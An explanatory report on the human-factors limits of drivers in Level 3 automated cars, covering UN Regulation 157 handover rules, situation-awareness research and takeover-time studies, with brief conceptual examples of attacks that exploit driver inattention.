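# Cognitive vulnerabilities of drivers in Level 3 automated cars

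## What Level 3 automation asks of the driver

Level 3, or conditional automation, means that the car does all the driving within set conditions. The driver may stop watching the road to read, answer mail or watch a film, but must take over when the car signals. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels in its document J3016, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere). Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold Level 3 cars, and since 2021 a United Nations regulation has governed how car and driver hand control to each other.

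Level 3 automation relies on the assumption that a driver who has spent half an hour on something else can, within seconds, understand the surrounding traffic and drive safely through it. Human attention, memory, judgement and trust have predictable limits, and at Level 3 those limits can lead to a crash, either through an ordinary fault or because an attacker deliberately exploits them. How much this matters compared with purely technical dangers, such as a spoofed sensor or a hacker controlling the brakes, depends on what the driver can be required to do and how quickly.

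### Levels 2, 3 and 4

At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its speed while the driver supervises all the time. According to SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver intervenes "as necessary" and takes over the whole driving task immediately whenever the situation requires it. Once a Level 3 system is on, the driver stops supervising and becomes the fallback, or "fallback-ready user". A Level 4 car is its own fallback. In an older SAE wording, which appears in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, it copes "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately" to a request.

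The driver's duty changes in kind between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, gives a rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". The UN rules for Level 2 assistance, published on EUR-Lex, leave responsibility with the driver because the assistance never takes over the whole driving task. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (the hardware and software together) performs all of it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes even crash avoidance in that system's job.

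Engineers and regulators often say that a design keeps a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers two different jobs. A Level 2 driver must watch the road and correct the car at all times, so a driver who looks at a phone is failing at the job. A Level 3 driver can look at a phone, as the car's maker advertised. That driver is out of the loop, neither controlling the car nor following the traffic until the car asks them to take over. A Level 2 driver can in principle catch an error that the car has missed. At Level 3 there may be no human check on a silent failure (an error that comes with no warning or request), because nobody has asked the driver to look. Listing "the driver" as a safeguard is therefore ambiguous unless the level of automation is specified.

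The distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 is less sharp than it used to be. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, SAE's latest revision accepts that a Level 3 car may perform some of the fallback itself, for instance by stopping. It remains a Level 3 car because the stop is a backup for when the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, and the car is still designed to rely on the driver responding.

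SAE International does not specify how quickly drivers must respond to a request to take over. Its early summary sheet, *automated driving*, calls for the driver to resume the driving task "promptly". The United Nations has set specific times.

### One journey under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which amount to Level 3 on motorways. The original 2020 text allowed them to operate at up to 60 km/h. The amended text, in force since January 2023, raises the limit to 130 km/h and permits lane changes. Four supplements followed by mid-2025, and none of the summaries on the GlobalAutoRegs page that tracks them, *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments* (2022), describes a change to the handover times. The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and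 the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

A Level 3 motorway system must be off after every engine start, and the driver switches it on with a dedicated control. It activates only if the driver is buckled in the driver's seat and available to drive, the self-check finds no fault, the data recorder works, and the weather and road are suitable. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. These conditions define part of the operational design domain, which is the range of roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which engineers built the system. If one of them is no longer met while the system is on, the car must normally ask the driver to take over.

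The United Nations regulation doesn't require a driver watching a film on the central display to glance at the road, but the car must keep checking that she is "available". It must detect at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or a touch on the controls. Otherwise, it must warn her immediately and issue a takeover request (the UN's "transition demand") no more than 15 seconds later. If she unbuckles her seat belt or leaves her seat for more than a second, the car must issue the request without that delay.

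None of these signs shows that she knows what the traffic is doing, since people also blink and shift in their seats while watching a film. The check is useful for establishing that someone is there and awake, but this is much less than situation awareness, the driver's grasp of what is around the car and what will happen next. The check can also be slow. Manufacturers may build faster monitors, but if she faints just after giving the last sign, the slowest one the rules permit waits 30 seconds, warns her for 15, and then issues a takeover request that must run for at least another 10 before the car begins to stop because she hasn't responded. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h travels almost two kilometres.

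The car must request that the driver take back control when it reaches a situation it can't handle. For a planned event, such as the driver's exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event or a system failure, the request must come as soon as the car detects the problem, so the driver gets no request if the car fails to detect it. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling off a truck.

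The request combines a visual signal, including a picture of hands on a steering wheel, with a sound or a vibration. Her film stops, and the car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and, if it has not already done so, add a vibration or similar cue that she can feel.

The driver can take control by holding the wheel and either steering or using a pedal. Holding the wheel is enough if the car confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if her head movements are mainly directed at the driving. Stamping on the brake with no hand on the wheel slows the car but does not end the automation. Once she has switched the system off, no lesser assistance may automatically take over continuous steering or speed control. She therefore takes over all the driving at once, helped only by emergency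 braking, which stays on, and possibly by a steering correction that gradually fades out.

If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre: it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may begin no earlier than ten seconds after the request starts. The car should brake no harder than 4 m/s², except briefly to rouse her or in a severe failure, and it stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes to reach a safer place. She cannot use the system again until she restarts the engine.

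At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres, so if the driver doesn't respond to a request at top speed, the car stops more than half a kilometre further on.

The regulation also requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in a little over four seconds. That is too little time to rely on the driver to avoid an obstacle first detected at the limit of the sensors' range. The regulators intended the car to handle such an obstacle alone. They based the detection distance on braking at 5 m/s², which stops the car in about 130 metres. The ten seconds are for problems that the car detects in advance, or that still leave it fit to drive for a while. The time budget, which is the interval between the request and the moment by which the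 driver must be in control, is not guaranteed to be that long. In a severe failure the car may begin its stop at once, and the regulation notes that the car may then not meet the other requirements.

On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) sent governments a draft successor to Regulation 157. The draft, Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems in general and will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such systems will have to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) sets out a further amendment that would remove lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the scope of Regulation 157.

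### Level 3 on the market in late 2026

Few people can buy a car with Level 3 automation, and in Europe and America the number is shrinking. Mercedes's Drive Pilot reached American customers in 2023. According to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, it was the only Level 3 product they could get. Its top speed was always well below the UN limit. Mercedes told Carscoops that the system ran at up to 95 km/h in Germany and 60 km/h in the United States, where it worked only in California and Nevada.

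Company representatives then told WardsAuto that the facelifted S-Class for 2026 would not have Drive Pilot, while engineers worked on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (the UN's 130 km/h). By November 2026, Mercedes had suspended Level 3 development and expected fully autonomous cars no earlier than 2030, according to Auto24's Ukrainian report *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (2026). The German trade magazine Autohaus reported that month in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that Mercedes and BMW were both leaving Level 3 for the time being. In August, the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) had reported in *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) that BMW was ending Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series. Stellantis declared its own system ready in February 2025 but shelved it before any customer could buy it.

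The reasons are largely commercial. Mobility Global, an analysis firm quoted in the 凤凰网 report, blames the cost, the narrow range of conditions in which the feature works, and how seldom owners can use it. Part of the cost comes from backup hardware. Mercedes told WardsAuto that moving from its new Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly require adding fully redundant steering, braking and power supply. If the steering assistance fails in a Level 2 car, the supervising driver is supposed to be ready to steer, but a Level 3 car has to keep itself on the road until a driver who may be reading takes over.

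Mercedes is replacing Level 3 with systems that the driver must supervise. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a door-to-door system that Mercedes rates as Level 2 and a hands-free function for approved highways, both due across the United States in spring 2027. The hands-free function will work at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), well above Drive Pilot's top speed.

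General Motors, by contrast, plans an "eyes-off" system for an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, followed by large SUVs and pickups and then crossovers, though Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, found no date for the wider rollout. According to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, Volkswagen's local group in China has a permit to test Level 3 cars in the city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, though the test permit does not allow sales.

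Some critics think carmakers should skip Level 3 altogether, and carmakers have partly done so. Few Level 3 cars have reached customers, and the best documented of them drove slowly, so most of what researchers know about Level 3 drivers comes from simulators and Level 2 cars.

### Cognitive vulnerabilities and cognitive attacks

The vocabulary for treating the driver as a weak point comes from computer security. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) describes cognitive attacks as those that exploit vulnerabilities in human cognitive processes to change how people behave and so damage the system they are part of. These vulnerabilities can be in perception, attention, memory, or the "mental operations" of reasoning and deciding. Attention, for example, gets worse when people multitask, are tired, or have to sustain it for a long time,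 and people can miss a change in plain view.

Their examples are mostly emails and control rooms. They cite a finding that people fall for phishing more readily when phishing attempts are rare. Applying this to a driver who gets a takeover request once a month would be an analogy, and only studies of drivers could show whether it holds.

Adapted to cars, the term "cognitive vulnerability" means a predictable limit of human attention, memory, judgement or trust that a fault or an attacker can turn into harm. A cognitive attack is a deliberate attempt to cause harm by exploiting such a limit. This definition of vulnerability is broader than the one in computer security because it does not require an attacker. Huang and Zhu distinguish cognitive security from "cognitive reliability", and most of what can go wrong in a Level 3 car on an ordinary day is a matter of reliability.

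Three cases need separating, and the driver with the film can stand for all of them. Suppose that roadworks close her lane.

In the case with no attacker, every component of the car works correctly. The car detects the cones and prompts the driver to take over. She looks up, grips the wheel and swerves into a van in the next lane that she hadn't seen.

An attacker could target the driver by triggering false takeover requests. After six in one morning, she may stop believing them and ignore a real one at a set of traffic cones. Or the first false request may startle her into wrenching the wheel on an empty road. Either can happen with the sensors and steering working properly, because the harm comes from what she believes.

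An attack on the car can succeed because the driver does not correct the car's error. For example, someone tampers with the lane markings before roadworks, and the car follows them towards a barrier without issuing a takeover request. The driver would have steered back if she had been watching the road, but she is watching a film.

Huang and Zhu make a related distinction between proactive attacks, which try to change where people direct their attention, and reactive attacks, which exploit existing inattention. The false requests are proactive, while the altered markings are reactive and depend on inattention that Level 3 permits during the journey.

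A purely technical threat is different from all of these. If an attacker disables the brakes and locks the steering, she will crash however alert she is. One test is whether a driver in her place who was awake, watching the road and holding the wheel would still crash. If so, the threat is technical; otherwise, her state of mind was part of the cause. The test won't always give a clear answer, because an alert driver would catch some drifts towards a barrier and miss others. It also doesn't put the blame on her, since the rules allowed her to watch the film.

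## How drivers lose situation awareness while the car drives

Whether an alert driver would have avoided a crash depends largely on what that driver knows about the traffic. This knowledge is called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots, wrote its standard definition, and *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers of automated cars, still uses it. The definition has three levels. Perception is noticing what is nearby, comprehension is understanding what it means, and projection is anticipating what it will do next.

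The driver in the earlier example, whose film stops for roadworks, is travelling at 100 km/h, and a van 25 metres behind her in the lane to her left is doing 120. Perception means seeing the cones ahead and the van in her mirror. Comprehension means realising that the cones end her lane and that the van is about to fill the space she wants. Projection means working out that the van is gaining by about 5.6 metres a second, will be alongside in four and a half seconds, and will leave a gap behind it. With perception alone she may steer into the van, but if she manages all three, she eases off, lets it pass and pulls in behind.

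A driver can see where a van is from one glance at a mirror, but she has to keep looking or look again to judge how fast it is closing. Projection, which means predicting what will happen next, therefore tends to come last.

### Out of the loop

A driver who is controlling the car herself maintains much of her situation awareness as a by-product of driving. She checks the mirror because she is about to change lanes, and she remembers the van because she has just decided to let it go first. When the car makes those decisions, she has less reason to look or to remember. A laboratory experiment in the 1990s found the same effect with a navigation task. After the expert system that had been helping them failed, people took longer to decide what to do, and this delay was associated with poor situation awareness. The most likely cause was that they had shifted from working things out themselves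 to passively taking in the system's results.

Human-factors researchers call the loss of situation awareness during automated driving the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide it into trouble noticing that the automation has failed and trouble working out what state the system is in. A takeover request can help drivers only with noticing the failure.

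In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves operators, mainly in industrial plants, poorly prepared to take over. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot, which tend to be the hard ones. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so she needs more skill than average, but she has less because she is out of practice. She also lacks what Bainbridge called working storage, a running picture of the process made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture.

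Bainbridge also argued that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for rare faults for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This is an argument against Level 2, which requires drivers to keep watching. Level 3 follows Bainbridge's reasoning by dropping that requirement, but this makes the takeover harder because a driver who need not watch is even less aware of the current situation than one who watches badly. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored dividing a task between person and computer as another remedy, so that the person stayed involved. Level 3 does not keep the driver involved in this way while the system is on.

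For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge advised having a reliable automatic response, or not building the process at all if the consequences of a failure would be too severe. The UN rules partly follow the same logic by making the car responsible for handling sudden obstacles. The driver's awareness matters most for problems that give her a few seconds to respond.

### What the driver loses and how fast it returns

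Drivers lose situation awareness most obviously by looking away from the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road while the car drove, compared with 75.4% while they drove themselves. Banning films would probably not close that gap. Cai and colleagues gave their 34 participants no non-driving task in a Level 3 simulator, but during automated driving the participants still spent long periods looking at the tablet that displayed the car's status.

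Drivers can look back at the road quickly, but they need longer to understand the traffic around them. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched 1- to 20-second animated clips of traffic and then recreated the scene in a top-down view. Viewers needed about 7 seconds to know how many cars there were and where, and up to 20 seconds to also know which were faster or slower than their own. After the UN's usual minimum of ten seconds to take over, a driver might therefore know that a van is behind her but not that it is catching up.

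Those times are probably optimistic for a real car. The viewers only had to watch, whereas drivers in Pipkorn's experiment first looked more at the instruments when a request came, and the share of their gaze there reached 40%. An obvious danger can also keep people from looking elsewhere. In their 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed participants one-second clips, some with a stationary car ahead. By the end, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when there was a stationary car, compared with 48% when there was none. With longer clips, the danger did not significantly affect how well people rebuilt the scene.

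A driver who isn't steering also loses the feel of the car. When she steers, she senses grip and crosswind through the resistance in the wheel, and she learns from small corrections how strongly the car responds. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. In a car, the automatic steering could hold a straight line despite a softening tyre, and the driver would feel the pull only when she took the wheel. If she has also lost the feel for how much to steer and when, she has to try an input and wait for the result. She may then overcorrect, and she can't easily tell whether the car or her own last movement caused the problem.

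A driver feels the wheel again as soon as she holds it, but she takes longer to regain smooth control. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), a review from Virginia Tech, cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. The study can't show how much of this delay came from the missing feedback, because the drivers had also been looking away and did not know when the automation would disengage. Skill that has faded over months is a separate problem, for which Bainbridge recommended regular practice.

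Boredom makes a driver less alert even if she never looks away from the road. Passive fatigue is sleepiness that comes from having too little to do, rather than from effort. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests smells and sounds as reminders, links greater sleepiness and lower readiness to long stretches of automated driving with little to do. The study used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, with only basic monitoring of the road, to create this state. A sound can get a drowsy driver's attention at once, but there is no reason to think it clears 20 minutes of sleepiness within a time budget of ten seconds. The 7-second figure came from people watching short clips, and it would be risky to assume that a drowsy driver could match it.

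The participants' task in that experiment was closer to a Level 2 driver's job than to watching a film. A film may keep a driver more awake than an empty motorway does, but it takes up attention and memory that she will need for the traffic, and she may still be thinking about the plot after the request to take over. Lu and colleagues cite work by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, who found that drivers engaged in another task quickly got their eyes to the road and their hands to the wheel, but the task impaired their processing of the traffic, and they kept to the centre of the lane less well. A camera that checks eyes and hands would therefore have judged them ready too early.

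How much a task interferes with driving depends on the kind of task. Christopher Wickens's influential multiple resource theory treats seeing, hearing and thinking as partly separate resources. Reading competes directly with looking at the road, while a phone call leaves the eyes free but takes up some of the driver's thinking. However, Hua and colleagues also report a finding by McKerral and colleagues that continuing with a non-driving task may help drivers build and maintain awareness over time, which conflicts with proposals to restrict such tasks. One possible explanation is that the task kept people awake by countering passive fatigue. If so, a Level 3 driver would do best with a moderately absorbing task that she can drop easily, rather than with nothing to do.

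### How researchers measure awareness

Estimates of what drivers know depend on how researchers ask. In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, an experimenter freezes the simulation and asks the driver questions such as where the nearest car was and what it was about to do. The method's great strength is that researchers can check the answers against what was happening in the simulation. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* used this technique and found that drivers answered more accurately in simple traffic scenes than in moderately or highly complex ones.

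Freezing the scene and questioning the driver also tests memory, because the driver may have used a fact and forgotten it by the time the question comes. Lu's participants rebuilt the scene from above, which also required them to mentally rotate the view from the driver's seat. Researchers can't freeze real traffic, and *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* notes that driving researchers have used the technique almost exclusively in simulators. In that study, 100 people answered questions online about replays of real drives in Las Vegas, so they saw real traffic but were not sitting in the car.

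Eye tracking avoids the interruption and produces a continuous record. It shows where a driver looked but not whether she understood what she saw. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, show how much the two can differ. They recruited 42 people for a Level 3 simulator study and analysed the 27 with usable data. The participants either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages, until the car gave them five seconds' notice to take over. The researchers combined pupil size, eye-movement duration and fixation duration over the five seconds before the request into one score related to awareness.

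The score was the strongest contributor to a model that sorted takeovers by reaction time. On a held-out fifth of the 108 trials, the model was right 82% of the time, or about 18 times out of 22. The score describes how drivers' eyes behaved before the request, when many were presumably looking at a screen, so it may well reflect how absorbed they were. Wan and colleagues call it a proxy, and it can't show whether any driver knew that a van was there.

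Questionnaires are cheap and can cover comprehension and projection as well as perception, but people can't report what they failed to notice. A driver who has missed a van may sincerely rate her awareness as high. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) had participants in a Level 3 simulator rate their awareness from 0 to 3 every 30 seconds on a phone beside them. The participants also played Tetris whenever the car prompted them to. The researchers then trained a model on eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and driver characteristics from 44 people. Its predictions correlated at 0.78 with the ratings, which is a good result for predicting how aware drivers feel, but the researchers didn't check the ratings against what the drivers knew. Being asked twice a minute may also have made participants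 look up more than they otherwise would.

### Awareness, decisions and the traffic itself

Lu and colleagues tested whether people who know more about a traffic scene make better takeover decisions, as they should if awareness makes takeovers safe. The 32 participants were nearly all male students in their twenties. Each watched 28 clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat of an imaginary automated car. After each clip, they chose whether to evade left, evade right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

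The accuracy of participants' reconstructions was only weakly linked to the quality of their decisions. People who placed the wrong number of cars, or put them in the wrong positions, decided about as well as everyone else (correlations of 0.01 and −0.07). Only errors about relative speed were associated with worse decisions (−0.43), and that correlation fell short of the researchers' strict significance threshold. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly swerved right, 31% of them afterwards left that car out of their reconstruction.

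Forgetting may be part of the explanation. Participants had up to five seconds to decide and another ten to rate the danger before they began rebuilding the scene, so they could have forgotten some of what had guided their decision. A good decision may also need very little information. To swerve right, a driver needs to know only that the right lane is clear, and a complete map of five cars would not help. Either way, a low score on a general awareness test is poor evidence that a particular driver would have crashed. The speed result does fit the roadworks example, where the right decision depends on how fast the van is closing.

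Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared how well situation awareness and spare capacity predict takeover performance. Spare capacity is how capable a driver feels minus how demanding the situation feels. In a Level 3 simulator, 57 drivers each took over nine times, in three traffic densities and after three versions of a memory task. They had seven seconds to avoid a collision each time. Using the 466 usable takeovers, the researchers first predicted each outcome from age, experience and driving style, then measured how much the prediction error fell when they added awareness or spare capacity.

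| Outcome predicted | Fall in error from adding awareness | Fall in error from adding spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (not significant) |
| Time to look back at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (not significant) |
| Time to the first deliberate control action | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| How risky the takeover felt | 13.0% | 25.9% |

Situation awareness helped to predict drivers' reflexes, but it did not significantly improve predictions of deliberate action or the feeling of risk once the model included spare capacity. A driver monitoring system that checks only for quick reactions could therefore pass a driver who is about to be overwhelmed.

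These results warrant caution because the takeover requests came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, so no driver had been out of the loop for long. The drivers also rated their own capacity after each takeover, when a driver who had just been frightened would probably give a lower rating. This may partly explain why the ratings predicted how risky the takeover felt.

The traffic situation can also affect a takeover more than the driver's state does. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) put 38 drivers in a simulator in which an automated car asked them to take over, either for a pedestrian who walked into the road or for a crashed or stopped vehicle. Before the request, the drivers were holding a conversation, doing a spoken memory task or doing nothing. With no task, they needed about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and about 6.5 seconds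 less for the vehicle. Conversation and the memory task changed the duration by less than half a second, which was not significant, although the researchers had expected them to make takeovers slower or less stable. Drivers also rated takeovers after the memory task as less mentally demanding than those after doing nothing.

This is good evidence that the hazard affects the manoeuvre, but weaker evidence that distraction is harmless. Azimi and colleagues measured duration from the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedals, which leaves out any time she lost in noticing and understanding the hazard. Both tasks also left her eyes free, whereas watching a film would not. And a pedestrian who is still moving may take longer to get past than a stationary vehicle, however aware the driver is.

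Wan and colleagues appear to contradict them, since the takeover scenario made no significant difference to reaction time in their experiment. But neither of their scenarios, an empty stretch of motorway and an exit to a service area, included a hazard, and they timed only the press of a button. Their two non-driving tasks made no significant difference to that time either. A driver can press a button without knowing anything about the traffic, and she needs to know about the van only when she starts to change lanes.

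## From takeover request to stable control

To take over, a driver has to notice the request, look up, return her hands and feet to the controls, understand the traffic, choose a manoeuvre, begin it, and bring the car under stable control. Pressing the takeover button completes only the early part of this process. The steps overlap and don't always come in this order. She may have a hand on the wheel before she understands the traffic, or brake before deciding where to go.

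### What takeover time includes

Researchers usually report takeover time, which an ISO standard defines as the interval from the request to the start of manual driving. They disagree about when manual driving starts. Some count the first physical sign, such as a hand on the wheel or a pressed button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 papers for the journal *Human Factors*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) count the first deliberate input, generally taken to be a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%. They chose this later point partly because the earlier one hardly varies, since drivers reach for the controls about equally fast in different situations, probably by reflex. But at a threshold of 2 degrees, a startled twitch of the wheel also counts as a takeover.

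| Step | What researchers can observe | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | Nothing directly | Part of takeover time |
| Look up | First fixation on the road | Part of takeover time |
| Hands and feet back | Hand on the wheel, button press | Part of takeover time |
| Understand the traffic | Answers about the scene | About 7 s for the positions of other cars, up to 20 s for their relative speeds |
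| Choose a manoeuvre | Nothing directly | Part of takeover time |
| Begin to act | First deliberate steering or braking | 2.72 s on average across studies |
| Stabilise | Steadiness of steering and lane position | Up to 40 s |

The time to act comes from a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which the review summarises. The times for understanding come from the laboratory study with animated clips, and the time to stabilise comes from Merat and colleagues' simulator study. Because the rows describe different people doing different tasks, their times can't be added together. But the gap between the times for acting and understanding is large enough to suggest that drivers typically act several seconds before they could describe the traffic around them.

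Liang and colleagues ran a simulator experiment with nine scenarios, one for each combination of traffic density and memory task, and predicted drivers' response times from age, experience and driving style alone. The predictions were typically off by 0.7 s for how soon a driver would look at the road or press the takeover button, and by 1.3 s for the first deliberate input. Prediction errors are only a rough guide to how much drivers differ, but these suggest that much of the variation arises after the driver's eyes and hands have returned to driving.

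Feng (2026) similarly argues in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, a position paper with no new data, that a driver's first control input is an incomplete measure of readiness, because looking, understanding and being able to control the car develop at different rates. In one example, a car nearing roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready," but may have understood the situation or may simply be complying.

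### Averages and slow drivers

Takeover times vary widely around the average of 2.72 s. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies, mean times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. Some of this variation comes from traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task needed 2.58 s in light traffic and 3.52 s in heavy traffic, with standard deviations of about 1 s and 1.2 s. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 s. Age made no significant difference in that experiment, but Li and colleagues found that among drivers who were reading, older ones took 4.33 s and younger ones 3.61 s.

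Individual times also vary widely within one experiment. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) analysed 479 takeovers from the nine-scenario experiment, whose participants were aged 18 to 72. Drivers who felt the task just matched their ability took about 3 s on average, and the model errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 s.

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, with most drivers taking over quickly and a few taking much longer. A driver who has a laptop on her knees, or who doesn't at first understand the warning sound, can take ten seconds. A time budget based on the mean will be too short for these drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

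### When a fast response is a bad one

The roadworks example shows why takeover time alone is a poor measure. The van in the next lane will be alongside in four and a half seconds. If the driver starts steering two seconds after the request and needs two or three more to move across, she will steer into the van's path as it comes alongside. Another driver might check the mirror first, ease off the accelerator after three and a half seconds and let the van pass, avoiding a crash despite the longer takeover time.

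Researchers judge takeover quality mainly by how hard the driver brakes, how far she turns the wheel, and how short the time to collision becomes. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. These measures can conflict. Gold and colleagues treated a longer minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and gives the driver behind less time to react.

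*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which fast responses came with smaller safety margins, abrupt braking or large sideways movements. In Liang's analysis, however, drivers who began to act within one or two seconds of the request braked more gently, kept larger margins and felt less at risk than slower ones. Easy situations may explain part of this, since an empty road allows both a quick start and a gentle manoeuvre. The time to collision also shrinks while a driver hesitates.

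Traffic density had the clearest effect on takeover quality. Nobody crashed in the nine-scenario experiment, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. They were also less satisfied and more worried. Harder memory tasks also reduced the minimum time to collision, but had no significant effect on how hard drivers braked or steered. A demanding task can therefore reduce a driver's safety margin without causing abrupt braking or steering that would reveal it.

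Drivers' own ratings of their performance can't reliably replace these measurements. Liang and colleagues found that the most satisfied drivers tended to be confident, be comfortable with risk, and glance only briefly at the side mirrors. This may be partly because hard situations require more checking and are less pleasant. But a driver who didn't check the mirror and was lucky would also report a good takeover.

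### Takeovers in real traffic

Most takeover experiments begin with a request and end soon after the driver has avoided an obstacle. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines takeovers on ordinary roads, using 16,446 twenty-second recordings from 364 drivers. The cars were at Level 2, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and many took over without any request. The researchers excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and analysed the remaining 6,206.

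In about two-thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the assistance switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The danger often kept growing afterwards. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the assistance switched off.

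This delay partly follows from the geometry. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed, and *b* how much harder the driver brakes than the vehicle ahead. The time to collision is *s/c*, and it changes at the rate

−1 + *sb/c*².

The time to collision therefore starts to rise only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, this takes braking of about 0.8 m/s². At twice the closing speed it takes 3.3 m/s², which is firm braking. Avoiding a collision requires only half as much braking, *c*²/(2*s*), so the time to collision can keep falling for a while even though the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a crash.

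Most of these takeovers were undramatic, even though the margin shrank. Across all the takeovers with a closing gap, the median of the lowest time to collision was 12.8 s before the switch and 8.7 s after it. Margins were smaller in 323 cases of rapid closing that Wang and Zhou identified among recordings they had selected for signs of danger. After the driver had taken over, the time to collision fell below two seconds in 40% of these cases.

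Wang and Zhou also estimated how long drivers took to resolve the conflict, either by restoring the earlier time to collision or by no longer gaining on the vehicle ahead for at least a second. In the 2,031 cases where drivers were closing on the vehicle ahead, the median was 2.1 s, and about a quarter of the conflicts remained unresolved after 5 s. Most experimenters' definitions of takeover time exclude this period.

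These figures can't be applied directly to Level 3. A Level 2 driver who decides to brake has usually seen the reason for it, while a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film has to find it first, so she may take longer than 2.1 s. On the other hand, a Level 3 car should request a takeover well before the gap becomes dangerous, whereas many of the Level 2 drivers stepped in because the gap was already closing.

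### Do simulator times hold on the road?

Takeover times have been shorter in real cars than in simulators. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers' tests of automated cars in California. The manufacturers' mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 s, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 s, less than half of Zhang's 2.72 s. Liang and colleagues treat the gap as a warning about simulators, but it may have as much to do with the drivers, because test drivers' job is to watch the road, while many participants in simulator studies were busy with something else.

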